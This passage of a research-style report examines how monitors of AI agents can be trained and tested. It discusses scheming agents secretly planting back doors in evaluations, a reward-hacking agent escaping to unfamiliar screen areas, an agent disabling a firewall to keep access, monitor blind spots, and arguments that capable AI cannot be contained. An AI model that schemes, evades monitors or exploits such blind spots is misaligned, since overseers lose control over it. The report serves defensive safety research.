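The catastrophes a monitor blocks never happen, so it can't learn from their outcomes. Reviewers may also check only the actions it flags. In both cases, the monitor never receives some of the right answers. Researchers study a version of this problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards.

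*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The paper adds a second process that determines whether the learner sees the reward. It calls this process a monitor, but "supervisor" is clearer here because the process reveals rewards and doesn't judge danger. Every action still earns a true reward *r*, but the learner receives either *r* or the symbol ⊥, which means "not shown". (The full model also allows a supervisor that reports rewards wrongly.) The goal is to earn as much true reward as possible, including reward the learner doesn't see.

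For example, a household robot that spills water gets a negative reward if its owner is watching. If the owner is out, the robot gets no reward signal (⊥), but the spill is just as bad. Parisi and colleagues argue that a learner mustn't read ⊥ as zero, or as a sign that all actions are equally good. Developers of monitors make this mistake when they label a deletion "harmless" because nobody complained, even though perhaps nobody has opened the archive yet.

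Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested whether a learner can predict rewards it doesn't see. Their simulated robot waters plants in a room, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. In one experiment, it saw rewards only in the left half of the room. Nothing it had seen showed whether watering was also good on the right. But a neural network that had learned to predict rewards on the left applied the same rule on the right, and the robot watered plants correctly on both sides. The average squared error of the network's reward predictions was nearly the same in the two halves, with a ratio of 1.004.

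The researchers then put cacti in the right half only and set the reward for watering one to −1. Cacti looked different from plants in the robot's input, but the robot had never seen the penalty, and it watered them about as often as it watered plants. The ratio of the errors was now more than two billion, mainly because the error on the left was almost zero. Predicting +1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of only 4. A developer who looked only at the observed half would have found nearly perfect predictions in both experiments and no sign that one robot was watering cacti.

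They tried to make the robot cautious about unfamiliar cases. They trained 500 reward predictors from different random starting points. Such predictors tend to give similar predictions for familiar cases and different ones for new cases. They then chose the robot's behaviour by repeatedly sampling ten predictors and optimising for the most pessimistic one or five. In a garden with several new kinds of plant, an ordinary learner watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode. The cautious learners watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary learner did.

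A monitor could use the same method to block or refer an action when its predictors disagree. This would have been worth trying on Road Runner, where the agent escaped to an unfamiliar part of the screen. It wouldn't help with the thousand deletions, because the 20 catastrophic commands look familiar and the predictors would agree about them.

### Constructed catastrophes

The most practical way to get positive examples is probably to build them. A developer can create a storage bucket, put the only copy of some fake customer records in it, and record an agent deleting it. This harms nobody, and the developer knows the label without an oracle because they chose what the bucket contains. Language models can now produce thousands of such cases.

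A monitor trained on constructed catastrophes may learn to recognise that a transcript was constructed, not that it is dangerous. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on 168 constructed catastrophes and a million harmless actions from real use, and every constructed transcript has the same small peculiarity, such as unusually tidy file names. The rule "block if the file names are tidy" then has perfect recall and few false alarms in training, but it could miss every real catastrophe.

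A model can easily identify which dataset an example came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts using a language model's internal features. A simple classifier using those features identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Some features that separated malicious from harmless prompts well stopped working when the researchers held out one dataset for testing. But the features that carried over to new datasets mattered more overall than those that didn't.

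If harmless cases are constructed in the same way, the marks of construction no longer predict the label. This removes one shortcut, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor works on real cases. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that the usual learning guarantees carry over if the synthetic examples cover the same range of cases as the real ones, with no part too thinly covered. If the synthetic examples leave out part of the real distribution, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and as wrong as possible on the missing part, however much synthetic data it is trained on.

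They also built such a classifier. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, 32,200 images in all, and trained a network on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. It misclassified at most 0.5% of synthetic test images and 99.25% of real ones. Nobody would train a network this way by accident. When they trained 90 networks normally on synthetic images alone, those that did better on synthetic images also tended to do better on real ones. The worst case is possible but seems unlikely without an adversary, and synthetic tests can help show which of two monitors is better.

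*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement for agent monitors. To study how to detect scheming, which means secretly pursuing a harmful goal while appearing to cooperate, the researchers generated 2,000 transcripts, half of which contained scheming. For 1,000 of the transcripts, one model wrote the whole transcript and revised it after another model judged how realistic it was. For the rest, a model instructed to misbehave interacted with a second model that made up the results of its tool calls.

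The monitors were language models that gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers chose among 15 prompts and three models using only the synthetic transcripts. They then tested the ones they chose on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. Half of the agents had carried out a secret harmful task, such as adding a back door to a company's cloud account.

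Monitors were scored by their average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. The best monitors from the two synthetic sets scored 0.853 and 0.866. Much of what distinguished scheming in the synthetic transcripts therefore also distinguished it in the more realistic ones. Further tuning on synthetic data mostly didn't help and sometimes hurt performance, apparently because it fitted the monitors to peculiarities of the synthetic transcripts.

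The gap between synthetic and realistic cases can't fully explain this ceiling, because a monitor tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the realistic environments scored 0.81, no better than the monitors tuned on synthetic data. The tuning was brief, so more of it might raise the score. Some of the remaining errors may occur because the monitors read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use. The agents schemed because the researchers told them to, so the test cases were also constructed. The researchers also excluded agents that attempted the secret task and failed, about 49% of those given one. A false-positive rate near 20% would be far too high when danger is rare.

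Construction has a further limitation when a fact is hidden from the monitor, because the developer chooses how often that fact is true. Suppose a developer builds 500 live buckets and 500 scratch buckets, and the monitor can see whether anything has read from each bucket in the past week. If 95% of the live buckets and 5% of the scratch buckets have been read, the monitor will learn that deleting a recently read bucket is catastrophic 95% of the time. In the thousand deletions, the read rates are the same but only 2% of the buckets are live, so the true figure is 28%. The developer can correct for this, but only by finding out the 2% from real use.

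The signal is harder to correct. A developer who has just created 500 live buckets has probably also just read from them, so all 500 would count as recently read. The monitor would learn that a bucket nobody has read recently is always safe to delete, and it would allow the deletion of an archive that auditors open once a year. Adding more buckets built the same way would only make it more confident. To correct the signal, the developer would need to know that the company has such archives, which they could not learn from studying monitors.

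Real cases are therefore most valuable for testing, and constructed cases cannot replace them. But the smaller of the two tests described earlier would need 29 real catastrophes, and few developers have that many. Most will have to use near misses instead, such as the real cases of overstepping that Anthropic used to test Claude Code's permission check.

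## Judging an action by consequences that have not happened yet

In a near miss, somebody stopped the action in time, so whoever labels it has to work out what would have happened otherwise. A monitor that holds each tool call before it executes has to make the same judgement about every call.

Suppose an agent proposes a nightly job that deletes any storage bucket nobody has read for 90 days. One of the buckets may hold the only copy of an archive that auditors open once a year. Whether it does is already fixed when the agent proposes the job, but the monitor can't see it. This uncertainty adds to the irreducible error for a monitor with that limited context, though looking inside the buckets would resolve it.

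Other facts don't exist yet, such as whether an engineer will open the archive in week ten, which would restart the 90 days, or whether the agent will switch off the backups in week eleven. The monitor can only estimate how likely these events are. It can still intervene in the agent's later choices, though, because switching off the backups would be a new tool call that it could block.

The monitor may also have the job's code and inputs in full and still be unable to predict which buckets the job will delete. If the code runs a long calculation to pick them, the code and inputs may determine the result, but the monitor may be unable to work it out in a reasonable time. Theorists have proved broad limits on predicting what programs do, and some have concluded that nobody could ever contain a sufficiently capable AI system.

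### The undecidability argument

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to any behaviour that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can correctly sort all programs by whether they have it. "Deletes a live bucket" is a behaviour of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "delete", which a checker can easily determine.

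*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) argues that no procedure can always recognise a virus, which is a program that copies itself into other programs. Suppose a procedure *D* could. Somebody could then write a program that runs *D* on its own code and infects other programs only if *D* answers "not a virus". *D* is wrong either way, because the program spreads if *D* clears it and does nothing if *D* flags it. An agent could use the same trick, with a script that contains a copy of the monitor and deletes a bucket only if the copy approves the script.

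Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to harm in general. Their argument has four premises:

1. A checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), takes any program *R* and any input *D*, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. There is an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time.
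3. Running a pure computation *T* on an input *I* harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world.
4. Somebody can write a program that runs *T* on *I* and then calls HarmHumans().

The program in premise 4 reaches the harmful operation if and only if *T* stops, so running the checker on it would reveal whether *T* stops, for any *T* and any *I*. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the checker in premise 1 can't exist. The proof's only assumption about harm is that some operation causes it, so the same proof rules out a checker for "destroys the only copy of live data".

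To get from this result to the claim in their title, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. A checker for that one machine would then have to handle every possible program.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that covers every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. A monitor can give up any of these properties.

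*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, replies that a method can be useful without covering every program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers routinely predict what a specific program will do, and have even verified that an operating system does what its designers specified. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, but it also accepts the impossibility proof only for arbitrary programs.

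Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't stay within such limits. CSER answers that engineers could design even a very capable system so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Today's coding agents are closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues describe, since they constantly write and run new programs. But even if the agent itself is unpredictable, a monitor can require every script it proposes to belong to a class that the monitor can check, and send back the rest.

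*A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) shows that if a program's behaviour has only finitely many distinct stages, a tool can always decide whether the program could reach a forbidden operation, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of stages. Cohen's procedure has to forecast what a program will do, including how it reacts to the forecast, whereas Bergstra and Ponse's tool examines a single continuation, which runs if it passes and is replaced by an alternative if it fails. A blocking monitor similarly has to determine what would happen if it allowed a given call. However, the tool's analysis stops at the first message to an outside system, so it offers no protection against what that system does next. The question also becomes undecidable again if the program has unlimited memory.

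A developer can also limit how far ahead the monitor looks. The monitor can then decide whether a script will delete a live bucket in its first ten minutes by running it for ten minutes on an isolated copy of the system. Strictly speaking, undecidability never applies to a real computer, because its memory is finite, but a finite computation can still be too long to run. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an abstract machine with only six internal states that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops.

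Diomidis Spinellis proved a related result for viruses of limited length that rewrite themselves as they spread. Recognising every variant of one such virus is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. In his construction, each generation of the virus tests the next combination of true and false values in a logical formula and records whether any has worked. To tell whether a certain variant will ever appear, a detector has to find out whether the formula has a solution. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 combinations. A program can also easily wait out a time limit. The 90-day job deletes nothing in its first ten minutes unless some bucket has already gone unread for 90 days.

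Accepting some mistakes is more promising, because the developer can choose which kind. A monitor could block every script that contains a route to a deletion in the production account, without working out whether the script would ever take it. This stops the program in premise 4 whether or not *T* halts. Spinellis similarly notes that a detector that flags everything with his virus's general form, whatever the formula, would raise a few false alarms but could run in time proportional to the program's length. Cohen suggested in 1984 that a useful detector might flag many harmless programs and miss some viruses. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise treats the impossibility as a reason to redefine the problem.

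Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions exist, but conclude that even the best will have a small error rate. That is true, but all of the errors can be false alarms. A checker that blocks whatever it can't confirm is safe will miss nothing, provided it has a correct account of what each operation does.

A checker that blocks every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones. If it blocked only finitely many, adding a list of them as exceptions would make it perfect, which the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone would want to run those harmless programs. CSER notes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. An attacker might make that effort, but would gain nothing if the monitor blocked the program.

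Computation isn't the obstacle for most of the dangerous calls in this report. It is clear without any simulation that the PocketOS command deletes a volume. The monitor lacks a fact about that volume, and the theorem doesn't apply to missing information.

### Learning what an action brings about

A monitor that can't calculate the consequences of actions might still learn them by watching what happens. Michael's *Causal Learnability* studies when this is possible. *On the Learnability of Causal Domains* (Michael, 2007) works out an earlier version of the problem in detail.

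In that version, the state of the world is a list of facts, each true or false. A causal law makes a fact true or false when certain conditions hold. An action triggers some laws, their effects trigger others, and so on until nothing more changes. The learner sees only the state before the action and the final state. In Michael's example, pressing a light switch makes current flow and heats a wire before the bulb shines, but an observer sees only the switch and the light.

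An agent's action can set off a similar chain of effects. Suppose an agent revokes an old password. A backup job that used it stops working, the storage system marks the job's past backups as abandoned, and a clean-up script deletes them. The log shows that the password was revoked and that the backups were gone the next morning.

Michael shows that, for some classes of causal laws, no efficient learner can recognise whether one state really follows from another even slightly more reliably than a coin toss, assuming that certain large numbers are hard to factor. This is true even when the learner can experiment by setting part of the starting state and can express what it learns in any form. The result also holds if each law has at most two conditions and the causal chains are short, growing only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

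To prove it, Michael translates any logic circuit into causal laws, gate by gate, so that the final state includes the circuit's output. The last laws set every other fact to true, which erases all traces of the intermediate steps. Anyone who could efficiently learn causal laws could therefore learn circuits, and earlier work had shown that this would make factoring easy.

Here the learner sees the whole starting state, which determines the result, so the irreducible error is zero. The difficulty is purely computational, as it was for the encrypted bucket names.

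These are worst-case results, and Michael points out that a real environment may be less difficult. *Causal Learnability* also combines what Michael calls very strong negative results with special cases in which learning is feasible and useful. Direct effects can be easy to learn even in an environment where chains of effects are hard to learn. If every law acts immediately and has at most two conditions, a learner can start by treating every pair of conditions as a possible cause of a given effect, then rule out a pair whenever both conditions hold and the effect doesn't follow. With 100 facts, there are only about 20,000 pairs.

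### How well language models forecast harm

Pretraining gives language models a lot of information about what actions do, so developers have begun using them to predict what will follow from an agent's proposed action. A model used this way is called a world model, and a guard uses its predictions to warn or stop the agent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how good these predictions are and whether they help in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

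A test of the forecasts alone used recorded runs from two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has office-style digital tasks with rules about permissions and private information, and IS-Bench has household tasks with physical hazards. Seven models were tested, though not all in both environments. Each was given a run up to some point, plus the next proposed action, and had to predict whether a particular action in the recording would be risky and which rules it would break. That action was the proposed one at horizon 1, the one after it at horizon 2, and so on, up to horizon 6 in HarnessAudit and horizon 3 in IS-Bench.

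Across the experiments, the forecaster received either the task's full safety rules or rules extracted from other examples, and in IS-Bench it sometimes received only general advice. It either judged the distant action directly or predicted the run step by step until it reached that action.

Several models' recall of risky actions fell sharply after horizon 1, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Because most actions were harmless, even the rule "always allow" had high accuracy, so high accuracy was little evidence that a model could detect risky actions. In HarnessAudit, Qwen3.5-27B's recall was lower at every later horizon than at horizon 1 under all four combinations of rules and method. At horizon 6 with the full rules, step-by-step prediction gave that model higher accuracy but lower recall than direct judgement, so choosing the method by accuracy would have meant missing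 more risky actions.

The decline wasn't universal. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept its recall comparatively stable when it judged directly, and some models in IS-Bench recovered at horizon 3.

The test was also harder than a monitor's job in one respect. A forecaster had to predict the exact step where something would go wrong, so if it predicted a leak at step 4 and the leak came at step 5, it was marked wrong at both steps. It also had to guess the agent's later choices, and the recording contains only one of the ways the run could have gone. A monitor deciding whether to allow a call usually needs to know only whether something bad is likely to follow, so its recall on that question could be higher than these results suggest.

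### Whether the forecasts make agents safer

Zhao and colleagues then let forecasts influence live agents. In one setting there was no forecast. In another, the agent could ask for one and was free to ignore it. In the strictest setting, a gate checked each eligible action, blocked those with a risky forecast and made the agent propose something else. The results for HarnessAudit, where all scores run from 0 to 100, were:

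| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

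The gate worked better in this environment than the paper's title suggests. It raised the safety score for all four agents, though two of them completed noticeably less work. Optional forecasts made two agents slightly less safe. On the household tasks, the share of runs that finished the task with confirmed safety rose with the gate from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and changed little for the other two agents.

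Forecasts also greatly increase token use. In HarnessAudit, the average task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with optional ones and 850,000 with the gate. In IS-Bench, the gate roughly tripled token use.

The researchers tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by altering it. When they replaced the gate's explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the forecasts, so that the gate blocked actions the model considered safe and allowed those it considered risky, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. With reversed forecasts, Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion.

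Forecasts may still be useful, because in the version with irrelevant text the gate still had the original verdict on each action. The agent lost the explanation, the numerical risk score, and the advice about rules and safer actions. The reversed forecasts probably did so well on safety because most actions had originally been judged safe, so reversing the verdicts made the gate block most of them. As with "always block", an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score beside it.

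The researchers also replaced the forecast with the actual result of the next step, which they obtained by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. For Gemini, this raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved completion. For Qwen and GLM, it was no better than the ordinary forecast. Many violations remained even with perfect knowledge of the next step, partly because of what happens after a warning. In one household run, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off. The strip had no switch the agent could use, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water.

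### Larger gains from trained forecasters

Zhao and colleagues took their forecasting method from SafePred, a guard for agents that operate computers. SafePred checks predicted consequences against written safety policies, and uses these predictions both to stop single steps and to revise the agent's overall plan. Like the forecaster in the experiments above, SafePred's forecaster predicts the next change directly and summarises risks that might emerge later. The mixed results are therefore relevant to this design, although the experiments didn't test SafePred's complete system.

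Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, report much larger gains with a forecaster trained for the purpose. SafeMCP runs on the server that gives an agent its tools. It predicts the state that a call would lead to and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. It also hides tools that could cause serious trouble in the predicted state. In the paper's example, an agent with administrator rights might disable a firewall to keep its access, but without the tool for disabling the firewall, it opens only the ports it needs.

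SafeMCP raised the safety rate of GPT-4o agents from 0.42 to 0.99 on ToolEmu, a set of simulated tasks in which vague instructions can lead to accidents, while their usefulness fell from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. Zhao and colleagues' gate in HarnessAudit raised safety by at most about 10 points out of 100.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues tested much older agents, which had more room to improve. They also trained SafeMCP on simulated runs that used tools from two of their three test sets, ToolEmu and AgentHarm, whereas Zhao and colleagues mainly used general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues describe transfer to new domains without much local data as an open problem. Their results are good evidence that a forecaster can work in a familiar environment, which fits Michael's findings,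 but weaker evidence that it can work in a new one.

They also found that training the system to predict consequences helped, but less than the final training stage, which rewarded correct safety verdicts and correct choices of tools to hide. On AgentHarm, where a lower score means that the agent did less of what harmful requests asked, the full system scored 0.19, compared with 0.26 without the prediction stage and 0.36 without the final stage.

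### Actions that remove the way back

A monitor can avoid much of the forecasting by checking whether anyone could reverse an action's effects, rather than predicting whether the action will end badly. When an agent deletes a volume through an interface with no undo, the deletion counts as irreversible even if nobody ever misses the data. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, the deletion is reversible for that long.

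Whether people could undo an action doesn't depend on what they later choose to do. A monitor can often judge this with little computation, since a tool's documentation may state whether its operations can be undone.

Wang and colleagues' formal model contains a version of this idea. They define a set of unsafe states that includes outright failures as well as states from which failure is unavoidable. To build it, start with the failures, then add every state from which all available actions lead into the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. (Their formula asks for the largest set that fits this rule, which would include every state, but they evidently mean the smallest.)

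If actions have predictable results, a monitor that can recognise when a state leaves no way to avoid disaster needs to look only one step ahead. Any sequence of actions that leads to disaster includes one that removes the last way to avoid it, and the monitor can block that action. Suppose an agent deletes a backup on Monday and the original on Tuesday. After Monday's deletion, someone can still make a new backup from the original, but Tuesday's deletion destroys the last copy. A monitor that checks each call against the current state would stop the second deletion without having foreseen it on Monday. Recall often fell beyond the first step in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so models are also more likely to answer a question about one step well.

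When outcomes are random, Wang and colleagues' set can exclude states that have no safe way out. If every available action has a 50% chance of failure, the state falls outside the set because failure isn't certain. A usable rule therefore needs a limit on the acceptable probability of getting stuck, like the τ that defined catastrophic risk.

Hidden facts remain a problem too. On Tuesday the monitor needs the information that the backup is gone. It can treat every action as irreversible unless the visible context contains evidence that it can be undone, but then it will flag many harmless actions. If the provider keeps no copies, all of the thousand deletions are irreversible, including the 980 that remove scratch files. "Irreversible" is thus a broad proxy concept, meaning a category that the monitor can detect and use in place of "catastrophic". Nobody can unsend an email, so a monitor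 that blocked every irreversible action would block all of the agent's emails. The monitor also needs some measure of what is at stake.

A monitor often doesn't have to choose between blocking and allowing an action, because it can ask for a reversible version. Suppose an agent wants to delete 1,000 storage buckets, 20 of which the company still needs. If the deletions take effect after 48 hours, the 980 harmless ones go ahead and the company has two days to rescue the other 20. The monitor still treats every deletion alike, but a delay is tolerable for both the harmless and the harmful ones.

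The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the loss. Customers would report a missing production database within minutes, so 48 hours is plenty. But the auditors won't look for their archive until next year, long after the provider has deleted a copy it kept for two days.

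## Harm that depends on intent and context: the experience of content policy

The harm in a request sometimes depends on who is asking and why. Suppose somebody tells a company's agent, "List the storage buckets that have no backup." An engineer who is setting up backups needs that list. An employee who was dismissed an hour ago and whose account still works could use it to choose what to destroy. The request and the correct answer are the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only the request has the same visible context *x* and has to treat them alike.

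For about twenty years, social networks have had to judge posts whose harm depends on intent and context. Their moderators remove posts that break written rules, but the same sentence can be a threat, a joke, a quotation or a complaint about someone else's threat. Courts judge intent too, but they can take months over a case, while a moderator, like a monitor, has to decide quickly and on little evidence.

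### Four degrees of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. Here they are for somebody who deletes the only copy of a company's records:

| State of mind | Test for a harmful result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A dismissed employee deletes the records to hurt the company |
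| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | An engineer deletes them to free up space, aware that there is no copy |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The engineer suspects that there may be no copy and deletes them anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | It never occurs to the engineer to wonder about copies |

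Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

The command and the loss are the same in all four rows, so a monitor whose only job is to save the records can ignore the differences. The differences matter when the action is innocent in itself, as with the list of buckets, because the person's purpose affects whether harm will follow. They also matter after a monitor blocks an action, because a saboteur will probably try again another way, while a negligent agent may only need a clearer instruction.

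A catastrophic decision doesn't require a bad purpose. Because it depends on what the agent could know, its standard is closest to negligence.

### What a transcript reveals about intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal test of whether an agent intended an outcome. Roughly, the agent intended it if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

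In symbols, let *a* be the action taken, *a*′ an alternative, and EU the agent's expected utility, meaning how good it expects the results to be. The agent intended outcome *o* if

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *o* guaranteed).

(The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting, and uses the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test, so that side effects don't slip in.)

Suppose two agents send the same command, which deletes some records and frees up disk space. The first values the free space at 5, doesn't care about the records, and subtracts 1 for the effort of deleting, so deleting is worth 4 to it. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the space were guaranteed anyway, but 0 if only the loss of the records were guaranteed. The agent would therefore skip the deletion in the first case and go ahead in the second, which means it intended only to free the space. The second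 agent values the loss of the records at 5 and doesn't care about space, so it intended only to destroy the records.

A transcript contains the command and may contain much about the alternatives, such as which tools the agent had. It also contains what the agent had read, which is evidence of what it expected to happen. But the test depends on how the agent values the outcomes, or on what it would have done if one of them had been guaranteed, and a transcript records only what the agent did. The agent's written reasoning can help if it is honest and complete.

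Someone who can rerun the agent can judge its intent better. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a person with heart attack symptoms should chew aspirin, and it told the person to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By their test, the model's first answer was intended to get the person to seek help. People can't be tested this way, because nobody can put a person back in the same situation with one fact changed.

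But the method can mislead. In another case, the added sentence named a dangerous substance, and the model refused a request it had granted before. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to spread dangerous knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the danger at first, or that the new sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. A monitor that has to judge a single call also usually has no time for such experiments.

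The test also covers only the first row of the table. The agent that wanted free space may have been certain that the records would be lost, in which case it destroyed them knowingly but not on purpose. A monitor that looked only for malicious intent would allow this.

For the lower degrees of fault, a more useful measure is the degree of blameworthiness that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Let δ be how much more likely the bad outcome was under the action taken than under an alternative, *c* the extra cost of that alternative (zero if it was no dearer), and *N* a number larger than the cost of any available action. The blame relative to that alternative is

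δ × (*N* − *c*)/*N*,

and the overall degree of blame is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose that deleting a bucket without looking inside has a 2% chance of destroying live data, and that looking first would remove the risk. The deletion is more blameworthy when looking would have taken less effort. With *N* = 10, the blame is 0.018 if looking takes 1 unit of effort and 0.004 if it takes 8.

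The 2% can be the probability that the agent should have assigned, even if its own estimate was different. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this standard to a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe because he never read the warnings he had received. To apply it to an agent, a judge needs facts from outside the transcript, because the transcript lists the files that the agent opened and the warning may be in a file that it didn't open.

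### Rules that a moderator can apply

Platforms mostly replace the question of what a user wanted with one that a reviewer can answer from the post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board that reviews some of its moderation decisions. One of the board's cases, *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, explains Meta's rule on slurs.

Meta's rule against slurs defines them as words that create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation against people because of a protected characteristic, such as their sexuality. Meta also keeps an internal list of words that count as slurs. A user may still repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or use it about themselves or in an empowering way. Since January 2025, these exceptions have applied only when the user's intent is clear.

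Meta doesn't ask its front-line reviewers to infer intent because, in its view, guessing can lead to bias and inconsistent decisions. Reviewers may consider intent only when it is "clear on the face of the content". The internal guidance for the first exception describes visible signs of condemnation, such as expressing disbelief at a slur or rejecting its use. These signs are a proxy concept of the kind described earlier, because the reviewer has to judge only whether the text denounces the slur, not whether the writer hates gay people.

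Proxies like these make decisions more consistent, but they lead moderators to misjudge posts whose meaning is clear to readers without being stated in the text. Satirists often say the opposite of what they mean. In a case about a meme, the Oversight Board found that Facebook had an exception for satire but had left it out of its public rules, and recommended procedures to give moderators the relevant context. Quotation causes similar problems. The Board overturned Meta's removal of a post that compared the Russian army in Ukraine to Nazis and quoted a poem calling for the killing of fascists.

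Hard cases can go through several stages of review. Software flags a post, a reviewer decides, the user may appeal to a second reviewer, and a few cases reach Meta's policy experts and then the Oversight Board. Each stage takes more time per case than the one before, so it can handle fewer cases.

Language models have begun to take over the lower steps. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. The model receives an instruction, a written policy and a post, estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy, and flags it if that probability is above a threshold. This is a probabilistic concept with a cut-off. The company can change a rule by editing a paragraph, without collecting new examples. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model built to apply whatever policy a developer gives it, in under 200 milliseconds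 on one data-centre chip. That would be fast enough to check each of an agent's calls, if the policy and the call were all the model needed.

### A poem in eight images

In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel of eight text images, which readers swipe through in order. The poem criticised the government and people who stayed at home while its policies hurt others, and it called on readers to protest. The second image contained two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women, in a line suggesting that readers might feel unaffected because they didn't belong to those groups or to several others.

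A day later, Meta's software flagged the second image and sent it to a human reviewer, who couldn't see the other seven. The reviewer decided that it broke the rule on slurs, so Meta removed the image and recorded a strike against the account. The user appealed the same day, but a second reviewer agreed with the first, so the user turned to the Oversight Board. After the Board took the case, Meta's policy experts looked at the post again, this time with all eight images in view, then restored the image and removed the strike.

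The first two reviewers may have been competent. Their *x* was a single image containing two slurs, and an abusive post could have contained the same image. The Oversight Board called it "virtually impossible" to recognise a permitted use from that image alone. The second review didn't help because the second reviewer was missing the same seven images as the first. Likewise, using a second model to check an agent monitor's verdict wouldn't help if both had the same context.

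The Board also found that Meta's internal guidance prevented reviewers from using context to determine intent, and that this would have led to the wrong decision even if they had seen the whole carousel. Anyone who gives a monitor more context therefore also has to let the monitor use it.

Even with the full poem, the Board concluded that the post touched on several written exceptions without exactly matching any. Meta's experts had read the poem as a condemnation of the government's rhetoric. The Board accepted that reading but thought Meta had missed a crucial point, that the poem also condemned people's indifference. Meta and the Board agreed on the label but not on the reason for it, which is tolerable when deciding one case but makes it harder to write a rule for later cases.

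### How often context changes the answer

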